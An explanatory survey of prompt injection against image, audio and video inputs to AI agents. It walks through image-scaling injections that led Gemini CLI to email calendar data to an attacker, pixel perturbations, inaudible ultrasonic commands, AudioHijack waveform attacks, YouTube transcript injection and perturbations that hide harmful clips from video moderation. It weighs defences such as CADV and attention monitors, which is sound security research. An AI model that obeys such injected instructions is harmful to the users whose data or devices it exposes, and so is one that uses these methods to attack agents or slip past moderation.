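Software often shrinks large images to fit a system's size limit before a model receives them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that look harmless at full size but show an instruction once shrunk. Trail of Bits used this kind of attack for prompt injection, while earlier versions had targeted older image-recognition systems that required a fixed image size.

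Nearest-neighbour sampling, the simplest way to shrink an image, copies some pixels and ignores the rest. If software uses it to shrink a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750, it keeps 750,000 of the 12 million pixels, or 1 in 16. The model sees only those pixels, so an attacker can alter them to form words in the smaller copy and leave the rest unchanged. A person who opens the original sees mostly unaltered pixels. In general, shrinking each side by a factor of *s* keeps 1/*s*² of the pixels, which is 25% for a twofold reduction and about 1.6% for an eightfold one.

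A method that gave all 16 pixels in a block equal weight would be much harder to exploit. If the attacker turned one black pixel (brightness 0) white (brightness 255), the block's average brightness would rise only to about 16, which still looks black. With nearest-neighbour sampling, the same change makes the pixel in the copy completely white if the software selects the altered pixel.

Two other common methods fall in between. Bilinear interpolation blends a few neighbouring pixels. Bicubic interpolation blends a block of 16 but gives some of them far more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate on those. All these methods can produce aliasing, the effect that makes a car's wheels seem to turn backwards in a film. When software takes samples too far apart to capture a fine pattern, the samples can form a different pattern that wasn't visible in the original.

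The attacker needs to know how the software around the model shrinks images, but does not need access to the model itself. Common programming libraries implement the same method in slightly different ways, so a picture designed for one may fail with another. Trail of Bits worked out what each product used by sending it test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, that each method distorts differently. An outsider can do this with any product that accepts uploaded images and describes them. The company also released a free tool that produces the attack images, so attackers no longer have to work out the mathematics themselves.

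The attack worked on six systems:

- Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's console for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, through a command-line program called llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Trail of Bits names no Gemini versions and gives no success rates, but says that many other products are vulnerable. It expects phones and other small devices to be at particular risk, because they more often resize images to a fixed size.

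The most serious demonstration was on Gemini CLI. The user uploaded an apparently harmless picture, and the program shrank it without showing the result. The agent then followed an instruction that appeared in the smaller version, and used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The demonstration depended on Zapier's default configuration, under which Gemini CLI approved every call to the connected tools without asking the user. If the user had needed to approve the email, the picture could still have misled the model, but the agent could not have sent the data without the user's consent.

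According to Trail of Bits, the safest course for developers is to limit the size of uploads and not shrink images. Users would then have to shrink large photographs themselves, but they could see the result. If the software has to transform an image, the company recommends showing the user exactly what the model receives, even in command-line programs and APIs. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original while the model received the smaller copy. The company argues that switching to a less vulnerable scaling method is not a robust solution, since the attack isn't limited to the three common methods.

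A preview helps only if someone looks at it, and an agent that collects images from web pages by itself may process dozens before anyone checks. An OCR scanner is more practical for such agents, but it must read the shrunken copy because the instruction isn't legible in the original. Trail of Bits considers the strongest safeguard to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This also protects against ordinary typographic injection, where the preview would show the same words as the original.

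### Pixel changes that contain no text

Small changes to many pixels can greatly alter the list of numbers that an end-to-end model's encoder produces, while the picture looks the same to a person. Bagdasaryan and colleagues calculated such changes with full access to the models they attacked. Companies don't publish the inner workings of their commercial models, so an outsider has to calculate the changes on a similar open model, called a surrogate, and hope they also work on the target.

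Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, tested this approach with an attack they call CrossInject. They first have an image generator draw a scene that depicts the attacker's task, such as a person polishing a text. They then alter a harmless image *I* so that several public encoders give it almost the same numbers as the generated picture *I*ₜ. With *K* encoders *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, each of which outputs a list of numbers scaled to the same length, they look for the pixel change δ that minimises the average distance

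(1/*K*) Σ ‖*f*ₖ(*I* + δ) − *f*ₖ(*I*ₜ)‖,

and they limit how far any pixel may change so that the image still looks normal. Using several encoders makes it less likely that the change exploits a quirk of just one.

In addition to using an image, CrossInject puts the attacker's instruction into a document or web page that the agent consults, and adds a specially calculated string of text to the user's command. An outsider usually can't alter the user's command, so the results for the complete attack overstate what a third party could achieve.

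Wang and colleagues attacked two agents they had built themselves, one for recipes and one for poems. Each ran on two open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. The attacker wanted the agents to do unrelated but harmless tasks, such as editing a text or judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

The researchers also removed parts of the attack in turn, which makes it possible to estimate what the image contributes. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the sentence-judging task when the instruction is in a local document.

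| Agent and model | Document only | Document and image | Document and altered command | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, Qwen2-VL | 25.3 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 97.0 |
| Recipes, Phi-3.5-vision | 76.3 | 81.0 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Poems, Qwen2-VL | 43.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 84.0 |
| Poems, Phi-3.5-vision | 52.0 | 76.0 | 67.3 | 90.0 |

The first two columns of figures describe an attacker who cannot change the user's command. On average, the altered image raised the success rate from 49% to 71%, with gains ranging from about 5 to 35 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the calculated changes in the complete attack with random noise of the same strength, the noise made almost no difference. The effect therefore comes from what the altered image resembles rather than from damage to the picture.

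Wang and colleagues tested an earlier method that works only through altered images, and it failed in every test they report. Another image-only method might do better, but the result suggests that altered images make an agent more likely to follow an instruction it finds elsewhere and cannot easily convey a new one. The complete attack also worked less well on the text-editing task, with success rates between 8.3% and 66.0% depending on the agent, the model and whether the instruction was in a document or a web page.

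The researchers tested the attack physically on a small self-driving vehicle that used Qwen2-VL. The vehicle had standing instructions to obey traffic rules and normally turned away at a stop sign. When the researchers gave it a user command to drive on, it did so in 4 of 10 runs. With the complete attack, which included an altered stop sign, it drove on in 9 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to be sure that the complete attack works better, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if it were no more effective than the plain command.

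As a defence, blurring images before the agent receives them lowered the success rate of the complete attack by less than 3 percentage points on average, and it did not help in two of the four cases, even though blurring smooths out small differences between pixels.

These results show some transfer, since Wang and colleagues calculated the changes without using the target models. However, most of the surrogates belonged to CLIP, a widely used family of encoders. Phi-3.5-vision also has a CLIP encoder, and the developers of Qwen2-VL built its encoder from a CLIP model, so the tests don't show whether the images would work on a model with an unrelated encoder. The success rate against the recipe agent with Qwen2-VL fell slightly when the changes were strongest, possibly because they had become too specific to the surrogates.

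Both targets were open models, so the results don't show how well such images would work on closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. These models can read text in images, so an attacker currently has little reason to make an altered image when written words in a picture may be enough. That could change if OCR scanners become common, because an altered image contains no words for them to detect.

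## Instructions carried by speech and sound

When a user gives an agent an image, the request almost always comes separately, but a recording can contain both the request and the material it refers to. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of using models that take in sound. In audio analysis, the sound is material, and the user wants a transcript, a summary or the name of a song. In voice chat, the sound may contain the user's command, material for the agent to work on, or both. For example, a claims handler might say "open a claim for this customer" and then hold the phone to a loudspeaker playing the customer's message. The agent receives one continuous sound, with nothing to mark where the handler's command ends and the customer's words begin.

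An agent's microphone picks up the user and everyone else in the room, along with televisions, video calls and public announcements. The agent's owner can decide which files it opens but has little control over who speaks near it.

According to *You Are the Trigger*, a single end-to-end model can transcribe speech, translate it, answer questions about it and produce tool calls from it. Such a model has access to the voice itself but may not notice when a stranger is speaking, since earlier research that Billa cites found that speech models relied on the words even when their task was to recognise emotion.

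An attacker can speak an instruction plainly in a recording, play sound over the user's speech, or alter audio too slightly for listeners to notice. Only the last method requires access to a model's internals.

### Plainly spoken instructions in a recording

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) compares how five end-to-end models respond to spoken instructions. The user typed a question about a research abstract and attached a recording. The researchers had used a synthetic voice to add a different question about the same abstract to the recording. The attack succeeded if the model answered the spoken question instead of the typed one. In one case, the user asked about the limitations of web-based visualisation systems and got a list of their strengths.

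In another test, the researchers added the wordless sound of a flushing toilet. When the user asked where a conversation was probably taking place, the sound changed the answer from an office to a bathroom. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The warning was a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that told the model to ignore competing instructions in the audio.

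| Model | Spoken question | Spoken question, with warning | Background sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 97 | 95 | 74 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct | 90 | 68 | 90 |
| Salmonn-7B | 52 | 25 | 36 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 8 | 2 | 68 |
| Phi-4-multimodal-instruct | 6 | 4 | 81 |

The models differ widely on spoken questions. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human volunteers more than 80% of the time on average, so small differences in the table mean little, but judging errors cannot explain a gap between 97% and 6%. The high rate for GPT-4o-audio-preview may partly reflect its purpose, since it is supposed to answer spoken questions in a voice chat.

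The background sounds contained no instruction, so the errors they caused were of a different kind. A person who heard a toilet flush might also have answered "bathroom", so these rates reflect both how closely a model listens and how vulnerable it is. The study's text describes Phi-4-multimodal as one of the models that withstood background sounds, which is hard to reconcile with the model's rate of 81%.

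Resistance to one spoken attack also did not carry over to others. Qwen-omni-turbo ignored 92% of the spoken questions. But when it rated the sound quality of poor recordings, an added sentence declaring the recording to be the standard for the top score shifted its ratings by almost as much as the difference between poor and good recordings. GPT-4o-audio-preview, by contrast, followed nearly every spoken question but barely changed its answers when the added speech contained a stereotype about men or women.

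Across the five models, those that followed instructions better in general were mostly more vulnerable, and those with better safety training were less so. Five models alone are weak evidence of a trend, so in the published version Hou and colleagues also fine-tuned open models to strengthen instruction following and safety separately, and they report the same trends. The study relied largely on synthetic speech, so the results may not hold for accented speech or noisy rooms.

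### Ultrasonic commands

Attackers used sound against voice assistants before those assistants ran on language models. DolphinAttack (2017) gave assistants commands at frequencies above the range of human hearing, and NUIT (2023) used frequencies near the upper limit of that range.

Ultrasonic commands work because a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to its input, and a small part of it follows the square of the input. The attacker varies the strength of an inaudible high tone with the speech, as 1 + *m*·*x*(*t*), where *x*(*t*) is the speech and *m* is a constant. Squaring that strength gives 1 + 2*m*·*x*(*t*) + *m*²·*x*(*t*)², and the middle term is the original speech at its ordinary pitch. The assistant therefore receives a spoken command that people nearby can't hear.

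The microphone creates the copy at an ordinary pitch, so software that later discards high frequencies, such as OpenAI's sample code for an insurance line, does not remove it.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these older attacks typically assumed a quiet room and a silent device. A user talking to an agent drowns out much of what an attacker plays, so the researchers tested attacks that overlap with the user's speech.

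### Sound that competes with the user's speech

AudioAgentSecurity, a July 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, contains 2,160 attack samples made with ten methods. Its eight scenarios include smart homes, banking and navigation. In one sample, the user asks the agent to turn up the air conditioning while another voice tells it to switch off the burglar alarm. The attacker has no access to the model and does not need exact timing.

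The ten methods differ in what a person nearby would notice. Two are meant to be inaudible, including the one from DolphinAttack. Five distort speech until it resembles noise. The other three use audible speech that is hard for the user to follow because it is very fast, in a dialect or in a foreign language. The attacker also makes the instruction louder where the distortion allows it, and opens with a phrase that resembles a system notice. Phrases announcing that the previous task was complete worked best, succeeding in 61% of cases, compared with 20% for imitations of the model's own reasoning.

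Liu and colleagues ran the attacks on 11 agents, with an average success rate of 49.4%. Gemini 3 Pro (preview) had the highest rate, 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 27.0%. Flash-Lite is not necessarily safer, because even without an attack it carried out only 42% of the user's instructions, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Dividing each model's attack success rate by its success rate on the user's instructions narrows the gap considerably, to 64% for Flash-Lite and 74% for Gemini 3 Pro. This adjustment is rough, because the attacker's instructions may be harder or easier than the user's.

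Results for individual models also differ from those of Hou and colleagues. Qwen-omni-turbo followed 8% of the spoken questions in their test but 56% of the instructions here, while GPT-4o-audio-preview fell from 97% to 50%, so a model's result in one setup is evidently a poor guide to its result in another. Qwen-omni-turbo may have followed fewer in the earlier test because the user's request was typed, which let the model tell it apart from the recording, whereas here both instructions were spoken. That would not explain the fall for GPT-4o-audio-preview, which may have struggled to make out the distorted speech.

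The attacks left some signs that a user could notice. On average, agents completed the user's own task 76% of the time without an attack and 25% of the time with one. In the examples that Liu and colleagues print, the agent also states what it has done, for instance that the alarm is now off. A user who did not hear a second voice could still learn of the attack from the reply, but only after the agent had acted.

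These actions took place in a sandbox with more than 50 simulated tools. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent's response and tool calls followed the attacker's instruction. Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge this. Liu and colleagues warn that success in the sandbox does not prove that a deployed agent would do the same. A real banking app might ask for a password before raising a transfer limit. Some of the simulated tools are also implausible, such as one for corrupting all of a user's media files. The success rates are better evidence of which voice the models obeyed than of how much damage an attacker could do.

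### Tests in a room and on a phone

The main benchmark mixed the attacker's sound with the user's speech in software. This limitation matters most for the ultrasonic methods, which depend on a physical microphone, so Liu and colleagues also played attacks through loudspeakers.

The average success rate was 69% with the loudspeaker half a metre away and pointing at the device. It fell to 28% when the sound came from the side, at 90 degrees. Inaudible attacks weakened faster with distance than audible ones. Instructions in a foreign language succeeded in 10 of 12 cases at two to five metres, but the researchers ran only one case per model and distance.

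They then tested attacks on a Doubao AI smartphone, a commercial phone with a voice agent. Twenty volunteers asked it to check the weather and plan a route, without knowing when or how an attack would come. The inaudible attacks made the phone carry out the attacker's instruction about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. Many noticed the noise-like attacks. When the attacks used dialects or similar methods, volunteers often heard a voice but did not understand the instruction.

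In a separate demonstration, the phone's assistant turned on location sharing in a map app and sent the link to the attacker by text message. This is stronger evidence of real harm than the simulated tool calls because a commercial product performed the action, but it is one case on one model of phone. The inaudible attack required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, which an attacker would have to bring close to the victim. The volunteers all came from the researchers' laboratory, were between 20 and 40 years old and had passed a hearing test. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams but do not claim that either has fixed the problem.

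### Speaker verification as a safeguard

Speaker verification is a defence that compares incoming speech with a stored sample of the owner's voice, so that the agent obeys only its owner. Liu and colleagues argue that it suits agents poorly, because many devices have several users or temporary ones, and because a recorded or synthetic voice can pass the check.

Their own defence, CADV, needs no stored sample and instead checks whether the voices within a single audio input match. A separation model splits the audio into the dominant voice and a weaker track containing everything else. If the weaker track is loud enough to matter, another model turns each track into a list of numbers that characterises the speaker. CADV compares the two lists, adjusting the required similarity to the weaker track's loudness because faint voices are harder to characterise. Speech recognition then converts the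 weaker track to text so that CADV can discard laughter and interjections. CADV blocks the input only if the weaker track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words.

CADV detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the method. The table shows average attack success rates, in percent, with and without it.

| Method | What a listener would notice | No defence | CADV |
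|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | Nothing | 81.6 | 34.0 |
| High frequency | Nothing | 70.6 | 2.3 |
| Pulse | Noise | 75.5 | 25.1 |
| Noise texture | Noise | 49.0 | 6.2 |
| Spectral scramble | Noise | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Spectral inversion | Noise | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Whisper | Noise | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Foreign language | Speech that is hard to follow | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Dialect | Speech that is hard to follow | 56.2 | 18.8 |
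| Changed speed | Speech that is hard to follow | 42.3 | 20.4 |

CADV lowers the average success rate across the ten methods from 49% to 14%. Most of the remaining successes come from DolphinAttack, foreign speech and pulses, which still work at least a quarter of the time.

CADV's main weakness is that it blocks harmless commands when other people are talking. The researchers tested it on 200 harmless instructions in each of six noisy places. It wrongly blocked none of them in a station and at most 1.5% in street traffic, on a bus or in a park, but it blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. If one command in a thousand given in that cafeteria coincided with an attack, CADV would block about 146 harmless commands for each attack it caught, even if it caught 96% of attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious command instead of blocking it, but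 they acknowledge that this has a drawback. Users in the cafeteria would have to confirm about one command in seven and may soon stop reading the question.

CADV is also weaker against an attacker who replays or clones the user's voice. As designed, it needs two voices to compare, so an attacker who waits until the user stops talking may present only one. It makes little sense for recordings that the user supplies for analysis, such as meetings, where several speakers are expected. Even a reliable match would only show who is speaking, not whether they are authorized to instruct the agent.

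### Changes that listeners do not notice

An attacker who can alter a recording can inject instructions without adding a second voice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed this on PandaGPT in 2023, but did not limit how audible the changes were. AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, also requires that listeners not notice the changes and that the altered recording work whatever the user asks.

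The attacker in this threat model is a third party who can change a recording but cannot see or influence the user's request. The recording might be a music clip, an online video or the attacker's own contribution to a meeting that an AI assistant transcribes. An agent that fetches media from websites and chat messages on its own could also encounter it. To calculate the changes, the attacker needs the model's architecture and weights (the numbers it learned in training), which are available when a company publishes the model or a closely related one.

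AudioHijack alters the audio waveform so that the model's reply begins with words the attacker has chosen, such as an agreement to download a file. The model then continues from that opening and makes the matching tool call. Because the attack does not rely on a hidden spoken command, it also works on models that cannot follow spoken instructions.

Changes to a recording that are calculated for one request usually fail with another, because the model's reply depends on everything in its context. Chen and colleagues overcame this by calculating the changes for many sample requests at once, which removes those that depend on the wording of a particular request. They also favoured changes that drew the model's attention to the recording, because in failed attacks most of it went to the user's request. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the context contributes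 to the next token. In tests on Voxtral-Mini, clips made for a single pair of requests succeeded with new requests between 18% and 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal, while clips made for many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time.

### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open end-to-end models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, GLM-4-Voice, Gemma-3n, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. They wanted the models to misbehave in six ways:

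- claim that they could not hear the recording
- refuse the user's request
- state a falsehood as fact
- present a phishing link
- adopt a different persona
- misuse a tool

Each altered clip was tested on 100 requests that had not been used to create it. Average success rates across models ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the goal. These averages include one clear exception, SpeechGPT, on which the attack succeeded in only 15% to 42% of attempts. SpeechGPT converts sound into tokens from a list of just 1,000, compared with more than 16,000 for similar models, which leaves an attacker little room for fine adjustments.

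The researchers tested tool misuse only on the three models that support tools. They calculated success as the product of three shares: how often the model called the tool, how often the call had the correct form, and how often it ran with the intended content. Average success was lowest, at 79%, on a two-step task in which the model had to list the user's calendar entries and email them to the attacker. For Voxtral-Mini, the product was 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 59%. The first share was low because the model often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

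Phi-4-Multimodal ignored 94% of the spoken questions in the tests by Hou and colleagues, but AudioHijack made it misuse tools in 78% to 92% of attempts. Learning not to obey voices in a recording gives a model little protection against an attack that bypasses that decision and shapes the reply directly.

The attack is weaker in longer recordings. On Gemma-3n, altering 15 seconds of audio succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

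The claim that listeners won't notice the changes rests on measurements of the signal, not on a listening test. AudioHijack shapes its changes to resemble the natural echo of a room. Measured against a copy of the recording with ordinary echo added, the changes had less than 1/700 of the recording's power. They are quiet by this measure, but it leaves out the echo itself, so someone who knew the original might notice that it now sounded as if it came from another room. Few people would take this for an attack.

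### The Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure tests

Chen and colleagues also sent altered clips to three hosted voice agents, one on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. For each kind of misbehaviour, they chose 50 attempts that had already succeeded on a model they ran on their own computers. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini-latest (Mistral AI) | Voxtral-Small-latest (Mistral AI) |
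|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses the request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States a falsehood | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Presents a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopts a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

Because the researchers picked clips that had already worked, these figures measure how well successful clips transfer, not how often a new one would succeed. In the first two columns, the attackers also had an open version of the model they were attacking. Voxtral-Small was a harder test because its clips came from Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. Success rates were lower there, particularly for the phishing link, where the model has to reproduce an exact address.

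The tests therefore show a real danger for companies that offer a hosted version of a model they have also published, but they do not show that the attack works on closed models such as GPT or Gemini. Chen and colleagues say the attack still carries over poorly between model families. They defined the agents' tools themselves and did not test complete products or devices. They informed both companies and submitted examples of the attack.

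Simple defences did little. A warning with examples of injected instructions lowered attack success rates on Voxtral-Mini by less than 7 percentage points for most goals. When the researchers asked the model whether its own reply matched the user's request, it recognised 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless replies. It missed nearly all the refusals and claims that it could not hear, which look like honest answers.

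Monitoring the model's attention worked much better, because the attack has to draw the model's attention to the recording. A detector trained on attention patterns caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers made clips that drew less attention, the detector caught 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector needs access to the model's internals, so developers who use a hosted model depend on the provider to run it.

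### Attacks that survive conversion to a transcript

All these tests used end-to-end models, not cascaded systems, so the middle column of the table is inferred from how the attacks work. A cascaded system gives its language model only a transcript, so an attack reaches the model only if the speech recogniser turns it into words.

| Attack | Cascaded system | End-to-end systems tested |
|---|---|---|
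| Plainly spoken instruction | Survives as text | 6–97%, depending on the model |
| Ultrasonic command | Survives if the microphone recreates clear speech | 82% on average for DolphinAttack |
| Distorted or foreign speech under the user's voice | Survives if the recogniser writes down the second voice | 6–76% on average, depending on the method |
| Misleading background sound | Usually lost | 36–90%, depending on the model |
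| Waveform altered for an end-to-end model | Probably lost | 79–96% on average, depending on the goal |

A plainly spoken instruction survives transcription because speech recognisers are designed to transcribe speech accurately. The advantage of a cascade is that a text filter can then search the transcript for the instruction. But a plain transcript omits the differences between voices. If it runs the user's request and a stranger's instruction together, the language model receives less information about who said what than the audio contained. Ultrasonic commands should also survive transcription, since DolphinAttack was designed for assistants that relied on speech recognition.

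Speech under the user's voice is the most uncertain case. A recogniser may transcribe both voices, only the louder one, or a garbled mixture, and it can also invent words that nobody spoke. CADV blocks an attack only after speech recognition has found meaningful words in the weaker track, so the many attacks it stopped must have produced some text. These results only suggest what would happen in a normal cascade, because CADV's recogniser received the weaker track after separation, while a normal cascade would give it the mixture.

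A waveform altered to attack one end-to-end model is unlikely to make an unrelated speech recogniser transcribe the attacker's words. In a cascade, the language model would then receive a transcript of the original recording, and the attack would fail. Some end-to-end systems, such as OpenAI's Realtime API, use a separate recogniser to produce the transcript. A filter that checks this transcript might find only harmless speech while the voice model acts on the altered sound.

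Altered waveforms can also affect a cascade. Chen and colleagues cite earlier attacks that altered recordings to make speech recognition fail, in some cases by making it transcribe text the attacker chose. Some end-to-end models also share parts with common speech recognisers. Qwen2-Audio, for example, uses the audio encoder from Whisper large-v3. Clips made for Voxtral-Mini partly worked on another model with the same encoder, so a clip made for Qwen2-Audio might affect a cascade built on Whisper, though nobody in these studies tested this.

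Speaker verification needs the audio, so it can't be done from a transcript alone. A developer who wants both a text filter and speaker verification has to verify the speakers before the pipeline discards the recording, then attach each result to the corresponding words in the transcript.

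## Instructions carried by video

An agent that processes a video rarely receives the whole video. Depending on its tools, it may get selected frames, the soundtrack, the subtitles, or the title, description and transcript from the hosting platform. Some tools fetch only the text. The uploader controls most of this material, but a person watching the video normally notices only part of it.

| Route to the agent | Does a viewer normally notice it? |
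|---|---|
| Selected frames | Yes, unless they are on screen very briefly or the text in them is faint |
| Soundtrack | Yes, apart from changes too slight to hear |
| Subtitles | Only if the viewer turns them on, or if they are part of the picture |
| Title | Yes |
| Description | Often only the first lines |
| Transcript | Rarely, because the viewer has to open it separately |

A video frame can contain written instructions like any other image, and the soundtrack can carry the same attacks as any other recording. Video adds two difficulties: platforms attach text that viewers seldom read, and video contains so much visual data that software usually discards most of it before passing the rest to the model.

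### Instructions in a YouTube transcript

An early injection through a video used its transcript rather than the picture or sound. In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger added instructions to the end of the transcript of one of his YouTube videos, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. He then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to summarise the video. ChatGPT fetched the transcript through a plugin called VoxScript and followed the added instructions, telling a joke and calling itself a genie. Willison (2023) called it the first injection against a ChatGPT plugin he had seen in the wild.

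The instructions were in the transcript, so someone who watched the video would have had no reason to suspect anything. A tool that ran speech recognition on the soundtrack would not have received them, and comparing its output with the transcript would have exposed the extra lines. This check would also flag many legitimate transcripts, since uploaders correct names, translate, and describe sounds for deaf viewers.

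Rehberger's own account, Embrace the Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, adds that he tried the same injection on Google's Bard. It failed because Bard could not load the transcript, but Bard made up content or referred to other videos instead.

The demonstration did no harm. In Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger described his early examples as mostly amusing, then explained a more serious exploit that used plugins to reach private data. Any tool that passes an uploader's transcript to a model gives the uploader the same way to inject instructions, whatever the video shows.

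### Sixteen frames out of 3,600

A two-minute video at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames. Many models receive only a fixed number of them, taken at equal intervals, a method called uniform frame sampling. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, list models that take 8, 16 or 32 frames from a video and others that take one or two a second. (This is a different team from the one that built VPI-Bench.)

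Sixteen samples from a two-minute video are about eight seconds apart. A four-second scene can fall between two of them, leaving the model with no trace of something that every viewer saw. If the scene starts at a random point, the chance of missing it is about 1 − *t*/*d*, where *t* is the length of the scene and *d* is the gap between samples. In this example, the chance is 1 − 4/8, or one half. In a ten-minute video with the same 16 samples, the gap grows to about 40 seconds and the chance to 90%.

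Sampling has the opposite effect on a very short image. A single frame lasts 33 milliseconds, so a viewer might notice a flicker but could hardly read a sentence. If the software samples that frame, it makes up 1/16 of the model's visual input, 225 times its share of the video. An attacker who inserts one frame at a random point has only a 0.4% chance of having it sampled, since the software takes 16 frames out of 3,600. But uniform sampling is predictable, so an attacker who knew the number and spacing of the samples could put the frame exactly where the software would sample it.

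Omission, in which a model misses something people can see in a video, is different from injection through a brief frame, in which the model receives an instruction people overlook. If an insurer's agent reviews a customer's video of a damaged car and misses the four seconds that show an old dent, the insurer may pay too much, but nobody has taken control of the agent. To hijack it, an attacker has to get an instruction into the model's input, and the model has to follow it. Most research on video concerns omission.

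### Visible scenes that models failed to report

In August 2025, Cao, Song and colleagues tested whether video models detect violence, crime or pornography in otherwise ordinary videos. They assumed an uploader who wants to get such footage past an automated check and knows nothing about the model that runs it.

They attribute omission to three design flaws. The first is sparse sampling, and the second is compression within each frame. An encoder divides a frame into a grid of visual tokens, and many models then shrink the grid, for instance from 14 by 14 to 7 by 7, which keeps a quarter of the tokens and blurs small details. The third flaw is that the language model makes too little use of the visual information it receives. To test this, the researchers compared LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 with its image encoder, SigLIP. Both did well on harmless videos, but the encoder alone recognised considerably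 more of the harmful ones than the complete model.

The researchers then inserted harmful clips into 200 videos in three ways. They replaced four seconds of the video with the clip, put a small picture in the bottom right corner of every frame, or laid a half-transparent clip over the whole video. The corner picture took up a fifth of the frame's height and width, or 4% of its area. The researchers asked each model whether the video contained the kind of content they had inserted (violence, crime or pornography) and counted every "no" as an omission. The table gives omission rates in percent, averaged over the three kinds of content.

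| Model | Four-second scene | Corner picture | Transparent overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 100 | 71 | 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B-Qwen | 93 | 79 | 76 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97 | 99 | 93 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98 | 98 | 95 |

Sparse sampling can't be the whole explanation. 16 frames sampled from a two-minute video would miss a four-second scene about half the time, but the models answered that the scene was absent in 93% to 100% of cases, so they must often have given that answer even after receiving a frame from the scene. Sampling can't explain the overlay results, because the overlay was in every frame. ShareGPT4Video, which selects key frames instead of evenly spaced ones, did no better than the others.

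Even when a model correctly answered "yes", it could be wrong about when the harmful scene occurred. When the researchers asked for the time, one answer was 102 minutes and 58 seconds, in a video that lasted less than three minutes. A person checking an agent's report on a video therefore can't rely on the times the model gives.

Some of the omission rates are hard to interpret because a model that answered "no" to every question would score 100%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO did this for two of the three methods, which may reflect a tendency to answer "no" rather than an effect of the attacks. The evidence on LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 is better because its omission rate fell below 20% when the corner picture filled half the frame's height and width, so it could recognise the content when it was large enough. All five models are open and date from 2024, and the researchers left out larger ones that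 their hardware could not run.

More recent models also miss content in still images, where there are no frames to sample. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Making MLLMs Blind* that GPT-5 let through 98.6% of pictures containing harmful text that people could read, and Gemini 2.5 Pro let through 84.5%.

### Samplers that choose frames by relevance

One way to avoid omitting relevant frames is to choose frames according to the user's question. A small vision model scores how well each candidate frame matches the question, and the software keeps the highest-scoring frames. If a moderator asks about violence, violent frames should score well and reach the main model.

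Cao, Song and colleagues tested three prompt-guided samplers, DKS, AKS and FRAG, in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (September 2025, later revised). According to the revised version, the samplers help against a simple insertion. Models missed a four-second harmful scene about 90% of the time with uniform sampling, but 16.7% of the time on average with FRAG, which ranks frames by relevance alone.

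The researchers then slightly altered the pixels of the harmful clip so that its frames scored as irrelevant to a description of their content. They calculated the changes on public models, without access to the target or the moderator's question. The clip's relevance score fell from at least 0.81 to below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the samplers left out most of its frames. The models failed to recognise the harmful content in 84% to 97% of cases, depending on the sampler and the model. The six models were LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2, VideoLLaMA2, ShareGPT4Video, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B.

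The researchers counted how many of the clip's four candidate frames each sampler kept, to rule out the possibility that the altered pixels had simply confused the models that answered the question. Uniform sampling kept 0.92 on average with or without the changes, whereas AKS kept 1.69 without them and 0.71 with them. The failure therefore occurred largely during selection, so a better language model could not have recovered the missing frames.

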